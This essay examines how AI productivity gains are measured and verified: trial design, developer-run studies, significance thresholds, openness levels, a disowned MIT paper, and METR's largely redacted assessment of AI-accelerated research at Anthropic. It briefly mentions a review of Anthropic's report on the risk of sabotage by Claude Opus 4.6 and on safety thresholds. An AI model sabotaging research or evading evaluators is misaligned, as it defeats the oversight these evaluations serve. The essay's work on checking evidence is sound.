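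This design replaces the control group with an estimate of how long each task takes without AI. If the interpreter takes 40 hours by hand rather than the estimated 80, the true speed-up on that task is half of what the researchers report. The error cancels out when they compare two models, because both speed-ups are calculated from the same 80 hours. The library would therefore measure how quickly AI is improving much better than how much it helps. The tasks would also have to stay private so that models couldn't learn from them, and even then a model could learn from the many JavaScript interpreters already online.

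A fixed set of tasks also misses changes in what people choose to do. METR's paper *Task Substitution and Uplift* compares this to measuring inflation with an old shopping basket. According to PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*, the paper proposes that AI raises the value of people's work by more than it speeds up their old tasks but by less than it speeds up their new ones.

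The researcher who had an agent build a website for her data fits this pattern. AI didn't speed up her ordinary work, but it made her week up to 1.1 times as valuable and made her 3.9 times as fast at what she actually did. Testing her on a library of tasks from before she had AI would leave out the website and show that AI made no difference to her.

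## Who runs the test, and who can check it

Several ways of keeping trials up to date depend on an AI company's help. Only the company can keep a model version fixed for a year, or choose at random which customers get a new product first. Having the company run the trial itself is often simplest. Most of the team behind the first Copilot trial worked for GitHub or Microsoft, and Google ran the trial with patent lawyers.

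### What a developer knows, and what it stands to gain

A developer can start testing a model before anyone else can use it, so the results may come out while they are still useful. It also has records of how customers use the product, and it can afford expensive methods such as expert grading, which took roughly 2,000 hours for each model OpenAI tested in GDPval. Its engineers know how to set the product up properly, whereas an outsider might use a poor prompt and wrongly conclude that a good tool is useless.

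Outside testers may still rely on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten working days of access for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Developers who test their own products profit from good results. Kelly and colleagues warn that this can subtly influence which tasks and outcomes developers choose and what they report. Even an honest engineer who has watched the product succeed at certain jobs will probably think of those jobs first when asked for realistic tasks.

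A developer's study can still be useful if it gives enough detail. OpenAI's GDPval paper, for example, claimed a roughly hundredfold speed-up, but it also included the calculation that reduced this figure to 1.12 times for GPT-5.

Outsiders can also catch mistakes that a company misses. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

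METR could find the miscount because Anthropic had given it material the public didn't have, so it matters who can see the evidence as well as who runs the test.

### A stricter standard of proof

Kelly and colleagues (2026) offer 33 guidelines for trials of AI-assisted work, covering everything from choosing participants to sharing the data. They recommend, for instance, that researchers name a single primary outcome in advance, use the same scoring rules for work done with and without AI, and check both groups for harms such as lost skills. Researchers should also disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models, and who had the final say over the design, analysis and publication.

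In their most demanding guideline, Kelly and colleagues call for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes some effect. They would relax this threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than a thousand people per group.

Suppose researchers test a hundred AI tools, only ten of which have any effect, in trials with 80% power. At the usual threshold they will, on average, detect eight real effects and report 4.5 that don't exist, so more than a third of their discoveries are false. At the stricter threshold, with trials large enough to keep the same power, about one discovery in nineteen is false.

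But those trials have to be about 70% larger. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 170 people per group instead of 100. An AI company can afford that more easily than a university department, so a rule meant to make the evidence more reliable could mean that developers produce a larger share of it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle to follow their guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

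The threshold also protects only against chance. Judging by its confidence interval, the slowdown in METR's first trial has a p-value of about 0.03, so it would not meet the threshold. The Copilot trial of 2022 would, although it used one toy task and left out everyone who didn't finish.

### Four levels of openness

Kelly and colleagues also sort studies by how much of the work outsiders can check, and argue that researchers should make stronger claims only when outsiders can check more of it.

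| Level | What happens | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Researchers report whether they preregistered, shared their data and so on, and how | See what they did and didn't do, but only on their word |
| 2. Sharing | They put the plan, data, code and materials where others can get them | Rerun the analysis or try a different one |
| 3. Verification | A journal, auditor or other independent party confirms that the plan came before the data and that the code gives the reported results | Rely on those points without repeating the work |
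| 4. Repeatability | Independent teams rerun the analysis, try other reasonable analyses and collect new data | Judge whether the finding holds up |

A study that passes one of the three tests in the fourth level may well fail another. Kelly and colleagues cite large projects that repeated published research in the social and behavioural sciences. When other analysts worked on the same data, 74% reached the same broad conclusion as the original authors, but only 34% got closely matching numbers. When other teams collected new data, the effects were typically less than half the original size.

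METR's first trial with developers reached the second level because METR released data on each task. Lijo used that data to find that a different method for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. Readers can benefit from this analysis even if METR doesn't agree with it or never thought of it.

Readers can't find every error by checking shared data. A spreadsheet would not have shown that the developer had misreported his experience with Cursor, and only he could correct the error.

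### The paper that MIT disowned

The problem is more serious when nobody can vouch for where the data came from. In November 2024, an MIT economics PhD student posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to The Decoder, it reported that an AI tool at an American company with over a thousand researchers had led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

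The paper had not been peer reviewed, but it spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it.

In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a student's paper and none in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be marked as withdrawn from the public archive where the student had posted it. MIT had told the student to request this, but the student hadn't done so. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in a footnote to the paper, had taken their concerns to the university, and they advised people not to rely on the findings.

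MIT didn't specify what was wrong with the data. It used the word "misconduct" once, when explaining why it had acted, but it didn't state that anyone had invented the data, and it cited student privacy laws for not disclosing the outcome of its review. People who call the paper a proven fabrication are claiming more than MIT did. MIT also didn't find that AI fails to help materials scientists, so anyone who had relied on the paper has one fewer piece of evidence, not evidence of the opposite.

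The case also exposes a gap in the four levels. Rerunning the code on a shared dataset shows that the results follow from the data, but not that the data came from a real company. The checks that Kelly and colleagues give as examples of verification, such as confirming that the code runs, wouldn't show this either. To confirm where the data came from, someone has to contact the company or see the original records. A new study at another company might cast doubt on the finding, but that could take years, and a different result might only reflect differences between the companies.

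### An assessment with most of the key evidence removed

METR's late-2026 study of Anthropic had almost the opposite problem. The evaluators could see where the evidence came from, but readers couldn't see most of it.

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

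The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

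This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could have caused the change. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. The estimate also concerns how much faster models improve, which may differ from how much faster Anthropic's researchers work.

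Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

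Readers can still examine the benchmark estimate, though they can't reconstruct all of it from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when the index includes models Anthropic hasn't released. The interval in METR's main analysis is well above 1, which is fairly good evidence that progress had sped up. The published evidence for a full doubling is weaker, because the lowest alternative estimate is only 1.1.

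The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

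Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. After reading the public version, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public evidence gives an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

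### How independent the evaluators are

Since readers have to trust METR's judgement, METR's own interests matter. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

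*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. It has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

METR has published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. These findings are good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a disagreement might end its access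 altogether. SE Gyges's point about who controls that access would apply to any evaluator in the same position.

### Reasons to withhold evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Both are real concerns. A trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory shouldn't publish instructions for something dangerous. And if a report explained exactly how Anthropic had sped up its research, other companies could use it to speed up theirs, which would worry many of the people asking for more openness.

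A company can also use these reasons to hide an embarrassing result, and only someone who has read the redacted passage, such as an evaluator, can tell whether it has. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined all five redactions. It thought one should have been labelled differently, but found that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. The redactions in November were a much bigger problem because METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

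Participants' privacy is a stronger reason to withhold data in small trials. If there are only sixteen developers and the data include each one's project and years of experience, colleagues could work out who was slowest even with the names removed. Researchers can group experience into broad bands and replace project names with codes, but a re-analysis then can't compare projects by size or age. Alternatively, an archive could hold the full data, run other people's code on it and release only the totals.

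Outside auditors are the usual remedy for trade secrets. Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, and works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Auditing works well for factual questions, such as whether a company counted its survey answers correctly, but less well when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could at least show how much the conclusion depends on who interprets the evidence.

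Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that disclosure can't be complete. For example, METR's report on a hacking incident had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code.

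Companies could also agree in advance to publish redacted material after a fixed delay. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to a competitor a year later, because everyone will have newer methods. A delay doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether a safety threshold has been crossed, but evaluators have a reason to be careful if they know the evidence will come out. For urgent decisions, the government could see the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but suggests that Congress should ask for the rest.

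### What a public claim should state

A company that can't release its data can still describe its test precisely enough for someone else to run a similar one. At a minimum, it should state:

- the tool and its version, the dates of the test, and what people used in the comparison group
- who took part, how the researchers recruited them, and how many dropped out of each group
- what the tasks were, who chose them, and how the researchers decided which ones people did with AI
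- when the clock started and stopped, what counted as a defect, and whether the people checking the work knew which was which
- the result for every planned outcome, with an interval, and where to find the dated plan
- who paid, who could change or block publication, what they withheld, and whether the conclusion depends on it

An invented vendor could then replace "this assistant makes analysts 40% faster" with something like this:

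> In March 2026, 120 volunteer analysts from three banks wrote two-page company briefs. We took 960 requests at random from the banks' files, and a coin toss decided whether the analyst used version 5.1 of our assistant or only a search engine. Analysts left 31 briefs unfinished, 14 of them with the assistant. The average time from request to checked brief was 70 minutes with the assistant and 90 without it, a reduction of 22% (95% interval 16% to 28%). Auditors who didn't know which briefs were written with the assistant found a wrong or unsourced figure in 8% of those briefs and 5% of the others (difference 3 points, interval 0 to 6). We planned no other outcomes. We paid for the trial and wrote this summary. The plan, the times and the audit results are public. The banks' files are confidential, but an outside accountant compared a sample of the briefs with them and published a report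 that we couldn't edit.

The assistant saves 20 minutes per brief and adds three defects per hundred briefs, so a buyer can calculate that it breaks even if each extra defect wastes about eleven hours. If the true difference is six per hundred, the break-even point falls to about five and a half hours. A bank that already gives its analysts another AI model can see that the trial compared the assistant with a search engine, so it should expect a different saving. A sceptic can repeat the trial with other analysts and new requests of the same kind.
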